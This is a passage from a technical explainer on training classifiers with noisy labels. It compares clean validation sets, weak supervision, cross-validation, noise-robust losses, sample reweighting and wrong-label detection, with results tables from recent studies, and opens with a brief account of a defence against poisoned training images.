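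Training from scratch on the filtered data reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 95% without a defence. The removed images may not be the main reason for the drop, because accuracy fell just as much with Deep k-NN, another defence, which removed only about 205 images in one of these settings. The training procedure may have differed.

SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images and reduced attack success from 30% to 10% over 20 trials. It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

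The class balance of the clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 180–220 clean images when the clean set had equal numbers per class, compared with 1,500–2,200 when the set was drawn at random.

Collecting the 22 examples requires inspecting many more images, because two of the examples must be poisons. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to examine 200 on average to find two, and one who misses 86% of the poisons would have to examine more than 1,400. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if a poison gets into the verified clean examples, or if an attacker makes the poisons dissimilar to one another to avoid detection. They also expect the features may work less well on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as medical scans.

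### Checks before relying on a clean set

Two people should label each image in the clean set without seeing the original label, each other's answers or a model's prediction. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on nearly 100 of 1,000 images, which a third person can settle, and agree on a wrong label for at most about three. Shared misconceptions can make that last number much higher, so the labellers need written class definitions and, for specialised subjects, expertise. The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' ImageNet review took 67 seconds per image and agreed on 77%. At that speed, labelling 1,000 images twice takes 37 hours.

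If there isn't time to recheck everything, the images that every model gets wrong are a good place to start. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images missed by all 66 classifiers in one comparison had wrong labels, compared with 11% overall. For language-model benchmarks, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions on which stronger models are more likely to be marked wrong. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. A random sample of the images where the models agree with the label also needs checking, because a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes will repeat them.

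A table of the clean images by class, source and known subgroup will show gaps that an average hides. A random set of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data. The chance is the same for 1,000 images and a subgroup that makes up 0.1%. It is better to sample important rare groups deliberately and correct the overall error estimate for that. The same check should include a search of the training data for near-duplicates of the clean images.

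**A second clean sample.** New images collected some months later show whether the first set still represents the images the model receives. If a network has 20% error on the original 1,000 images and 25% on 500 new ones, the difference has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is probably real. The cause could be a change in the images or overuse of the first set. Testing on a few hundred images from the original collection that were kept unused shows which. If the error on them is close to 25%, the first set has been overused, and if it is close to 20%, the images have changed.

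## Is it better to train on the clean set?

Clean labels held back for validation could be used for training instead. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, raised this objection to claims that language models learn from a handful of examples. Developers often tuned these models on a large validation set, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on both sets. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, made the same comparison for weakly supervised learning, where cheap sources such as keyword rules label the training data.

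The experiments used eight English datasets covering news topics, reviews, question types, relations between words, and names in text. They compared five methods: ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, one-step reweighting, meta label correction, and two kinds of self-training (BOND and COSINE), in which a network learns partly from its own predictions. Every method started from RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Each experiment was run five times.

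With the full clean validation sets, which ranged from 178 to 12,000 examples, all five methods beat the weak labels. But fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on those examples beat all five methods in almost every case.

### What the clean labels were doing

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the clean validation labels with weak ones. The methods now barely beat the weak labels, and choosing their settings at random worked just as well. (The test with random settings used no validation data, so it left out reweighting and meta label correction, which can't run without any.)

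On MNIST, by contrast, noisy validation labels were good enough to choose a good stopping epoch even at 80% noise, probably because those errors were random. A keyword rule makes the same mistake every time. If it labels every review containing "great" as positive, it will mislabel one that says "a great disappointment". A network that has learned the rule will then score well on validation labels made by the same rule, even where they are wrong.

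The methods didn't need many clean labels for validation. Their gains mostly levelled off at about 30 examples per class, or 200 sentences for name-finding tasks. The exception was film reviews, where most methods kept improving.

The same labels were usually worth more as training data. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on them for a fixed 6,000 steps, with settings drawn at random from published ranges, so this baseline needed no validation labels. They compared it with COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods:

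- With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE was better.
- With ten per class, LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network, beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks. On the fourth, news topics, COSINE was still about a point ahead of LoRA at 20 per class, but a different add-on method beat it.
- For relations between words, direct fine-tuning needed 10 to 20 examples per class to catch up.
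- For names in text, 50 sentences were enough on CoNLL-03, but OntoNotes, which has 18 types of name, took 400.

Even those 400 sentences were only about 0.3% of the number that COSINE had with weak labels.

### Validating first, then training

Choosing a stopping point takes only a few bits of information from the clean set, so the network can still learn more from the same examples afterwards. Zhu and colleagues trained on the weak labels, using the clean ones for validation, and then continued training on the clean ones. After this second stage, plain fine-tuning did about as well as COSINE and reweighting, or better, even with five clean examples per class. Reweighting gained the least from the second stage, probably because it had already used the clean examples to guide training.

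Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replicated these experiments. The table shows their results for plain fine-tuning.

| Test accuracy | Clean only, 5 per class | Weak only | Weak, then clean | Clean only, 50 per class | Weak only | Weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 76.9% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 76.7% | 84.3% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
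| Film reviews | 63.0% | 81.9% | 79.4% | 86.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Question types | 60.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% | 91.1% | 67.8% | 91.0% |
| Chemical relations | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.3% | 70.7% | 58.3% | 73.7% |

"Weak only" still uses the clean labels for early stopping. With five clean examples per class, training on the weak labels before the clean ones added 5 to 21 points over training on the clean ones alone. With 50, it added at most 3 points and made almost no difference on three of the tasks. The noisy data is therefore quite useful when clean labels are very scarce.

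The second stage works largely through examples where the clean label corrects a wrong weak label. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean examples whose weak label was already correct. Performance was best when that share was around 50% and fell substantially when it was above 70%. When most weak labels are wrong, the clean set should contain plenty of corrections, but these experiments don't show whether the first stage would still help.

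Chemical relations come closest to that case. The original rules labelled only 49% of the test examples correctly, with random guesses used where the rules tied or gave no label.

### The case for weak labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue that weak labels did poorly because of the original benchmarks, in which most tasks had few classes and some had badly written rules. They tested harder tasks and measured how many clean labels clean-only training needs to match the better of the two methods that use weak labels. On Banking77, a task of sorting customers' questions into 77 kinds, it needed more than 1,000.

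| Clean labels | Per class | Clean only | Weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.6 | 37.8% | 66.7% |
| 250 | 3.2 | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| 500 | 6.5 | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 84.9% | 86.5% |

The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand clean labels is only 13 per class here, and by then the advantage of weak labels had shrunk to 1.6 points. On Amazon31, which has 31 product categories, weak labels were also still ahead at 1,000 clean labels, but their lead was down to one point at about 700 and 0.2 points at 5,800.

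The crossover point also doesn't count the clean labels used to write the rules. For Banking77, 250 correctly labelled examples were used to write them. Adding these to the clean-only set raises it from 250 labels to 500, which gives 75.2%, the same as the weak labels achieved with 250 clean labels. Reusing the rule-writing examples in the final fine-tuning would restore some of the weak labels' advantage.

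Weak labels helped more clearly on Claude9, where the task is to find unfair terms in online contracts. With all 200 clean labels, weak-then-clean training had an F1 score of 0.58, averaged over the nine classes, compared with 0.35 for clean labels alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.4% against 91.3%, because more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class. A random 200 would therefore contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined, whereas keyword rules can find many more.

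Better rules also help. For chemical relations, Zhang, Cai and colleagues rewrote some of the rules after consulting a doctoral student in neuroscience. This raised the share of correct labels among covered examples from 55% to 63% and moved the crossover in F1 score from 800 to about 1,600 clean labels.

### Why pretraining changes the answer

Image networks trained from scratch do worse with the clean set alone. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, training on only 1,000 clean images gave 46.6% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for reweighting, which also used the noisy images. A new network, unlike a pretrained one, has to learn edges, textures and shapes before it can tell cats from dogs, and a thousand images are too few for that. Noisy images can teach these features even if many of their labels are wrong.

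A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a linear model has $d$ coefficients, and we fit it by least squares to $n$ clean labels with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For normally distributed inputs, its average excess squared error is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$. Suppose also that unlimited weak labels would leave a fixed error $b^2$, because they are biased. Clean labels alone then win when

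$$n > d\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}\right) + 1$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $b^2 = 0.05$, that takes about 300 clean labels for 100 coefficients and 30,000 for 10,000 coefficients. Good pretrained features reduce the number of coefficients to estimate from the clean labels.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves more generally that training on weak and clean labels together beats every method that uses only the clean ones when the clean labels are few relative to the task's effective dimension (roughly the number of independent things to learn) and the best combination of weak sources captures most of the signal. The theory covers linear learners with squared loss, so it explains the pattern but can't give a threshold for a fine-tuned network.

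Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the amount of pretraining. The standard RoBERTa was pretrained on 100 billion words. Early in training on weak labels, its predictions matched the correct labels more often than the weak ones. Versions pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words fitted the weak labels faster and had difficulty becoming more accurate than those labels. The 10-million-word version has the same architecture as the standard one, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

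Pretrained image models behave similarly. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) report that a linear classifier trained on fairly few labels reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classifier used fixed features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabelled images. They then chose six harder tasks, including satellite images and eye scans, and compared fine-tuning on a few labelled images per class with four methods that also use many unlabelled images. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often did as well or better.

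This tests whether the extra images are useful, not whether their noisy labels are. It suggests that a pretrained network gains little from keeping images after discarding their suspect labels, at least with those four methods. Zhang, Mai and colleagues gained more from the unlabelled images by training on the combined predictions of several fine-tuned models.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning*, tested a closer parallel to weak labels. They started from a model pretrained on images and captions, and retrieved web images whose captions mentioned the classes they wanted. Over nine datasets:

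- Fine-tuning on the web images alone did worse than the best methods that used no labelled examples.
- Fine-tuning on a few clean images per class beat earlier few-example methods by more than 3 points.
- Training on both, then retraining only the final classifier on the clean images, beat them by more than 6 points.

As with text, the noisy data helped most when the model trained on the clean data last. But the web images had bigger problems than wrong labels. They looked different from the target images, and some classes had far too few examples.

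A pretrained network can still overfit to wrong labels. *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise* (2024) found that pretraining improved accuracy on medical images with noisy labels, but the larger of two networks still overfitted late in training. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) found that training a small number of added parameters worked better than fine-tuning the whole network under heavy noise, but worse on clean data. A practitioner might therefore train only a small number of added parameters in the noisy stage.

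Noisy data should also become useful again where pretraining is weak. In a test with Norwegian voice commands, Zhang, Cai and colleagues translated the text and the rule-generated labels from English. Training only on clean data took more than 1,500 labels to match methods that used noisy data, compared with about 1,000 in English.

### How many weak labels should a budget buy?

Larger language models need fewer clean labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) examined how to divide a budget between clean labels and weak labels that cost a tenth as much. A small language model produced the weak labels, and Llama-3 8B trained first on those and then on the clean ones. Validation labels counted towards the budget. The results are averages over three two-class tasks.

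| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels were weak, but roughly half the money still went to clean ones. At a budget of 1,025, nearly all the money went to clean labels. The budget excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model, so it understates the cost of the weak labels.

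On exam questions, training on 1,024 clean examples didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's training service differs from their own set-up. These models are two years old, and today's stronger ones may need fewer examples for tasks they can already do.

A few clean examples can help even when there is already plenty of decent, cheap training data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human-written training examples with synthetic ones on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Replacing 90% did little harm, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop in performance. Adding as few as 125 human-written examples to a purely synthetic training set improved performance, and matching that gain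 took at least ten times as many additional synthetic examples.

This doesn't settle what to do when most labels are wrong in a consistent way. In a two-class task with 60% of labels wrong, the first stage teaches the model the wrong answer, and training on the clean examples has to undo that. In that case, it is safer to start from the pretrained model and skip the noisy labels, unless results on a clean set show that the first stage helps.

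### Dividing 200 clean labels

Published comparisons rarely count the final test labels when they report how many clean labels a method needs. Zhu and colleagues had between 500 and 23,000 test examples per dataset on top of their clean training labels. Someone with only 200 clean labels has to use them for training, model selection and testing.

On the chemical relations task, which has ten classes, weak-then-clean training with the improved rules reached 62.5% accuracy with 100 clean labels and 68.5% with 200. Keeping 100 of the 200 for testing therefore lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and the resulting accuracy estimate still has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

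Model selection is the easiest use of the clean set to give up. Fifty validation labels are enough to detect a training run that failed completely, but not to reliably distinguish two settings whose results differ by a few points. Zhu et al. and Liu, Zhang et al. both got strong results with settings fixed in advance. Zhang, Mai et al. instead ranked settings by seven measures that need no labels, such as how clearly the predictions form clusters, and chose the setting with the best average rank.

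A useful method can also appear not to help when there is too little validation data. *LAMP* (2026) adapts pretrained image models and falls back on a simple baseline if its adjustments don't help on validation images. On satellite photographs with one validation image per class, it fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases. With four per class, it gained 3.3 and 4.9 points on two models, compared with 5.3 and 6.7 points with 540 per class.

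When training is unstable, it's better to use more of the clean labels for validation. *FewShotTextGCN* (2023) divided 100 labels between training and validation for a text classifier that didn't use a pretrained language model. An even split gave the best balance of accuracy and stability. Training on 80 labels gave slightly higher accuracy in Japanese, but the results varied more between runs. With only 10 training labels, the German classifier didn't learn at all.

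The best split also depends on how good the model already is. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. A small classifier, called a probe, estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and the system accepted answers that scored above a threshold. The aim was to accept as many answers as possible while guaranteeing, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted answers was at most 20%.

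For one model with a good existing probe, using all 500 labels to certify the threshold let the system accept 48.7% of answers. Using half of them to retrain the probe cut that to 5.1%, because too few were left to certify the threshold. With 1,000 labels, the system accepted more answers with retraining (64.9%) than without it (54.1%). On a harder dataset of pathology images, the existing probe supported no guarantee with any number of labels, so only retraining worked.

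Skipping the statistical guarantee doesn't solve the problem. Thresholds chosen only because they had at most 20% error on the labelled examples exceeded that limit on test data in 53% of cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds.

### What cross-validation can do

Cross-validation lets us use each clean example for both training and testing, though never for the same network. With 200 clean examples and five folds, we train five networks on 160 examples each and test each network on the 40 it hasn't seen. We then train the final network on all 200. If the first stage, on the noisy labels, uses no clean labels, we need to run it only once, and all five networks can start from the result.

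More splits improve the estimate further. The variance of the average score over $K$ random splits is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single split's score and $\tau$ is the covariance between two splits. Extra splits shrink the first term but leave the second, because they all reuse the same examples. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that $\tau$ is often smaller than the usual rule of thumb implies. On tissue scans and customer reviews, 20 splits reduced the noise from testing as much as making a single test set up to 11 times larger. In simulations with 5 to 100 labels the gain was smaller, but it was still growing at 20 splits.

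This estimate is an average over networks trained on 160 examples, so it describes the training procedure rather than any particular network. A network trained on 200 will usually do slightly better than the estimate, but the final run could still go badly wrong. A guarantee about the network that people will use requires labels that weren't used to train it.

Cross-validation is much less reliable for choosing between settings when labels are very scarce. Perez and colleagues used it with five labelled examples to choose among up to 16 prompts for language models. The prompts it selected closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest model, GPT-3, it selected the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

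A few dozen labels help, but how they are split matters. *FewNLU* (2021) compared three schemes on three language tasks with 64 labelled examples. With repeated random splits, the correlation between validation and test scores was between 0.71 and 0.95. With ordinary cross-validation, it was over 0.8 on two tasks and about zero on the third. Leaving out one example at a time gave −0.80, −0.51 and 0.20, so on two tasks higher validation scores tended to go with lower test scores. Tuning on few labels does less harm when all the candidates are reasonable. In *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023), tuning by cross-validation on as few as four images mostly reduced performance by less than 10% compared with using a large validation set.

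Any choice that depends on clean labels has to be made again inside each fold, using only that fold's training examples, or the score will overstate performance. These choices include when to stop the noisy stage, the example weights and the noise matrix. Bilevel methods therefore have to repeat the whole noisy training run for every fold, which may cost more than checking another 200 labels.

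## How well does training work without clean data?

A method that has no checked labels must rely on assumptions instead, because no method can return the right answer for every possible pattern of errors, as the five-contractor example showed. Nearly all such methods rely on the correct label being more common than any particular wrong one among images that look alike. Most also rely on an assumption about the order in which networks learn.

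### Ordinary training with more data

The simplest method without clean data is to train as usual and rely on the wrong labels to cancel out. In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues tested the limits of this method by adding more and more randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. The random labels were drawn from all the classes, including the correct one.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Share of labels that are wrong | Test accuracy |
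|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

In the MNIST test, training worked when the correct label was only one percentage point more common than each wrong label. For each digit, 10.9% of the labels were correct and each wrong label made up 9.9%.

But the training set grew along with the noise. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, ten random labels for every correct one makes 550,000 training examples, about 100,000 of them correctly labelled. The running example has only 10,000 correct labels. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 guaranteed correct labels with ten random labels for each, and 10,000 with fifty, which makes 510,000 examples in total. The experiments therefore show that networks can learn from very noisy labels if there are enough of them, but they don't show that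 a dataset of fixed size can lose most of its correct labels without harm.

Rolnick and colleagues also trained on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per correct one, making some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to the result for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. They didn't test what happens beyond that point.

### Trusting what the network learns first

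Small-loss selection assumes that networks learn correct labels before wrong ones, so a low loss early in training suggests a correct label. Co-teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks side by side. For each batch, each network picks the images with the lowest loss, and the other network trains only on those. The swap can help because one network may not have memorised the same wrong labels as the other.

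The method requires choosing how many images to keep, and Ma and colleagues note that selection methods typically rely on knowing the noise rate. It also favours easy images. Liu and colleagues point out that the network already predicts the selected labels well, so these images produce small gradients and learning slows. The selected images may also be too uniform for the network to learn harder ones.

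Semi-supervised methods keep the suspect images but discard their labels. DivideMix, which many later methods build on, works roughly as follows:

1. Train two networks briefly on all the labels.
2. After each epoch, fit two overlapping bell curves to each network's losses. The curve with the lower average represents correct labels, which gives every image a probability of being correctly labelled.
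3. Pass each network's division of the images to the other network.
4. Treat the probably correct images as labelled and the rest as unlabelled, and let the networks' predictions supply the missing labels.

UNICON, a 2022 successor, selects the same share of images from every class so that easy classes don't dominate the selection. It also trains the network to give similar images similar features.

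Liu and colleagues' own method, early-learning regularisation, doesn't divide the images at all. It adds a term to the loss that rewards the network for sticking to its earlier predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $p_i$ is the network's predicted probabilities for image $i$, and $t_i$ is a target computed from its past predictions. The extra term gets lower as $p_i$ and $t_i$ agree more. If the network correctly classified a cat mislabelled as "dog" early in training, the extra term pulls its prediction towards "cat", which offsets the pull of the wrong label.

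All of these methods fail if the network's first answers are wrong. Suppose 60% of cats are labelled "dog" and the rest "cat". A network that has learned this pattern has a loss of 0.51 on the label "dog" and 0.92 on the label "cat". Small-loss selection would keep the wrong labels, and a semi-supervised method would then relabel the remaining cats as dogs.

Methods that rely on these assumptions can still outperform methods that use a clean set badly. In the CleanRM comparison, for example, a selection method that used no clean data beat most of the methods that had clean labels.

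### Losses that uniform noise does not bias

Another approach changes the loss so that random errors cancel out. If $u_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, the mean absolute error is

$$\ell(y) = \sum_k |u_k - y_k| = 2(1 - u_y)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With $K$ classes, adding up this loss over every possible label always gives $2(K-1)$, whatever the network predicts. A loss with a constant sum is called symmetric. A randomly drawn label then adds the same expected loss to every prediction, so it favours none of them. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because random labels penalise confident predictions more than cautious ones.

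Mean absolute error is hard to train with, though. Its gradient on the labelled class's score is $2u_y$ times that of cross-entropy, where $u_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. At the start of training with 100 classes, $u_y$ is about 0.01, so the gradient is a fiftieth as large. Difficult images, whose labels get a low probability, therefore have little effect on training.

Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, but it still performs poorly at high noise rates. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 64.6% with clean labels to 20.8% at the heaviest uniform noise tested. A symmetric loss guarantees only that the noise cancels out on average, so a large network can still memorise the wrong labels in a finite training set.

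### Weighting with a noisy validation set

Ghosh and Lan use Meta-Weight-Net with a noisy validation set. The main network still trains with cross-entropy, but they judge the small network that chooses the weights by mean absolute error on the validation images. This applies the symmetric loss where memorisation is less of a danger.

The proof takes one line. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the validation labels is redrawn at random from all $K$ classes. The expected gradient for an image with correct label $y$ is

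$$(1-\eta)\,\nabla\ell(y) + \frac{\eta}{K}\,\nabla\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell(c) = (1-\eta)\,\nabla\ell(y)$$

The sum is constant, so its gradient is zero, which leaves the clean gradient multiplied by $1-\eta$. Meta-Weight-Net raises or lowers weights according to the dot product between the validation gradient and each training gradient. Multiplying by $1-\eta$ shortens the validation gradient but doesn't change the sign of any dot product.

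The proof holds for any pattern of errors in the training labels. In practice, however, the validation images usually come from the same noisy source, so the training errors would have to be uniform too for the proof to apply.

Noise in the validation labels also shortens the expected gradient, to a fifth of its length with clean labels at $\eta = 0.8$. If individual gradients vary about as much as before, averaging out the randomness then takes roughly 25 times as many images. On the same assumption, 1,000 noisy validation labels at $\eta = 0.6$ are about as useful as 160 clean ones, which may be plenty for a weighting network with only about 300 parameters.

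Ghosh and Lan's definition of noise rules out the hardest case. Because they redraw labels from all the classes, the correct label has probability $1-\eta+\eta/K$ and each wrong one has $\eta/K$. The correct label is therefore always the most common, even at $\eta = 0.99$. If a fraction $r$ of the labels instead changes to one of the other classes, the same calculation gives

$$\left(1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}\right)\nabla\ell(y)$$

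The factor in brackets is also the slope of noisy accuracy against clean accuracy from the section on early stopping. With two classes and 60% of labels wrong, it is −0.2, which reverses the gradient, so the method would favour mislabelled images.

Flip noise isn't covered either, because the errors no longer add up to a constant. Ghosh and Lan note that the bias disappears when averaged over every possible choice of partner class, but a real dataset has only one set of partner classes.

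The comparison covers three versions of Meta-Weight-Net, each using 1,000 validation images. With 40% flip noise, each class's mislabeled images are split between two other classes, while with 30% flip noise they are all assigned to a single other class.

| Test accuracy | Clean validation, cross-entropy | Noisy validation, cross-entropy | Noisy validation, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 86.5% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
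| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 63.3% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 87.0% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 57.4% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% flip | 66.8% | 66.4% | 66.7% |

Under uniform noise, switching the loss from cross-entropy to absolute error almost completely made up for the noisy validation labels. At 70% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by about 15 points over cross-entropy with noisy validation labels. Under flip noise, the choice of loss mattered less, and absolute error did slightly worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

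Meta-Weight-Net gains little from clean labels in these settings, but another method may gain more. On CIFAR-100 with 40% flip noise, Gold Loss Correction used the same number of clean images to estimate a noise matrix and reached 62.2% accuracy, about 5 points above all three versions of Meta-Weight-Net.

*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) reports a similar result for label correction on CIFAR-10. Noisy validation sets consistently worked better than the usual 1,000 clean images and about as well as 1,500 to 3,000 clean images. Since noisy labels cost nothing extra, this is an advantage for anyone whose label errors average out.

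### Do the validation labels matter at all?

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, propose an even smaller weighting rule, with three adjustable numbers. Each image's weight depends on the probability of its observed label and the highest probability of any class. After every training step, the method adjusts these numbers using a batch of validation images, which may be mislabelled.

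On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, accuracy was 75.20% without LiLAW, 76.55% with LiLAW and noisy validation labels, and 76.49% with LiLAW and clean ones. Moturu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend heavily on clean validation data. When they fixed the training noise at 20% and varied the validation noise from 0% to 90%, LiLAW's gain stayed between 0.56 and 0.67 points.

That stability is suspicious, because labels that are 90% wrong should be much less informative than correct ones. According to the paper's derivation, apart from limits that keep the three numbers in order, one of them can only fall during training and another can only rise, whatever the validation labels are. The labels affect only how fast these two change. LiLAW therefore seems to make little use of the validation labels, which may explain the stability. The experiment doesn't show that noisy labels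 are as useful as clean ones.

It isn't clear that the gain comes from discounting wrong labels either. With the default starting values, a label to which the network gives a probability of 90% gets a weight of 1.29. A suspect label, to which the network gives 1% while giving another class 90%, gets a larger weight of 1.72. Moturu and colleagues prove that two of the three terms in the weight separate right labels from wrong ones, but the proof doesn't cover the total of all three.

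Restricting what the network could learn had a much larger effect. Training only the last two layers of an image network pretrained on ImageNet gave an average accuracy of 74.7% over five runs at 50% label noise, compared with 46.3% for training the whole network. LiLAW added 1.5 points.

### Finding the wrong labels

Many methods that train without clean data depend on telling right labels from wrong ones. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested that step separately. Each method ranked the training images by how likely their labels were to be wrong, then flagged as many images as there were wrong labels. The score is the share of wrong labels the method missed. At 50% noise, random flagging would miss half of them.

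The most reliable method averages the network's predictions for an image over all epochs, then subtracts the highest average among the other classes from the average for the labelled class. The table compares this average margin with the loss at the last epoch, which is the simplest form of small-loss selection.

| Wrong labels missed | Loss at last epoch | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 8.5% | 5.7% |
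| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% flip | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% flip | 49.3% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 40% wrong | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 9% wrong | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| Clothing1M, 38% wrong | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N (web photographs of food), 19% wrong | 43.8% | 35.1% |

Detection worked well under uniform noise and much less well on real errors. On Clothing1M, an expert who corrected every flagged label would still leave about 11% of the dataset mislabelled. The benchmark also gives each method the number of labels to flag, which a practitioner wouldn't know. It has no results above 50% noise.

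Most methods for detecting wrong labels need measurements from before the network has memorised the labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that also works afterwards. For each image, the method computes the gradient of the loss and divides it by its total size. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient, but the gradient's pattern across the network's parameters still shows what kind of image produced it. The method compares this pattern with the average pattern of every class except the labelled one, relabels the image as the closest class, and flags it if the new label fits better.

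The method was tested on networks that had memorised at least 99% of their wrong labels, including some trained on the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10. It ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one 94–96% of the time, compared with at most 76% when ranking by loss. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 percentage points across 22 settings.

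The share of flagged images also gives a rough lower bound on the noise rate. In a sample where 39.4% of the human labels were wrong, the method flagged 28.9% of images after memorisation. The share of labels the network disagreed with after two epochs, before memorisation, was a much simpler estimate and nearly exact, at 39.5%.

Most of the errors the method misses are plausible ones. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between similar classes. The method compares each image with the average for its labelled class, so if most images labelled "cat" were really dogs, that average would look like a dog and the method could flag the real cats.

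### Results at 80% noise and above

The table lists recent results at very high rates of uniform noise, along with FasTEN (2021), described in an earlier section. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) proposes HRP, which also uses a small clean set. HRP extends one-step weighting by giving each image two weights, one for its label and one for the network's own prediction, so it can down-weight both. Most of the results without clean data come from *HamBR* (2026) and *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026). PSSCL, NCE and Jo-SRC are earlier methods that use no clean data, which these papers include for comparison.

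| Method | Clean set | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRP | Yes | – | 88.2% | – | – |
| FasTEN (2021) | Yes | 79.5% | – | 37.4% | – |
| UNICON, in Mao and colleagues | No | – | 89.4% | – | – |
| PSSCL, in Mao and colleagues | No | – | 62.8% | – | – |
| HamBR, 30 epochs | No | 80.3% | 62.3% | – | – |
| PSSCL, in *HamBR*, 30 epochs | No | 77.6% | 46.1% | – | – |
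| NCE | No | – | – | 35.2% | – |
| Jo-SRC | No | – | – | 23.8% | – |
| LiLAW, pretrained network | No | – | – | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Same network without LiLAW | No | – | – | 66.6% | 53.0% |

In the only direct comparison, on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, UNICON without clean labels scored 1.2 points higher than HRP with them. When label errors are uniform, using the unlabelled images well seems to matter more than having a small clean set.

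Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. PSSCL scored 62.8% in one paper and 46.1% in another at the same stated noise rate. That gap is larger than most of the improvements these papers report. The *HamBR* experiments stopped after 30 epochs, which may explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-100, pretraining accounts for most of LiLAW's lead, since the same network scored 66.6% without it.

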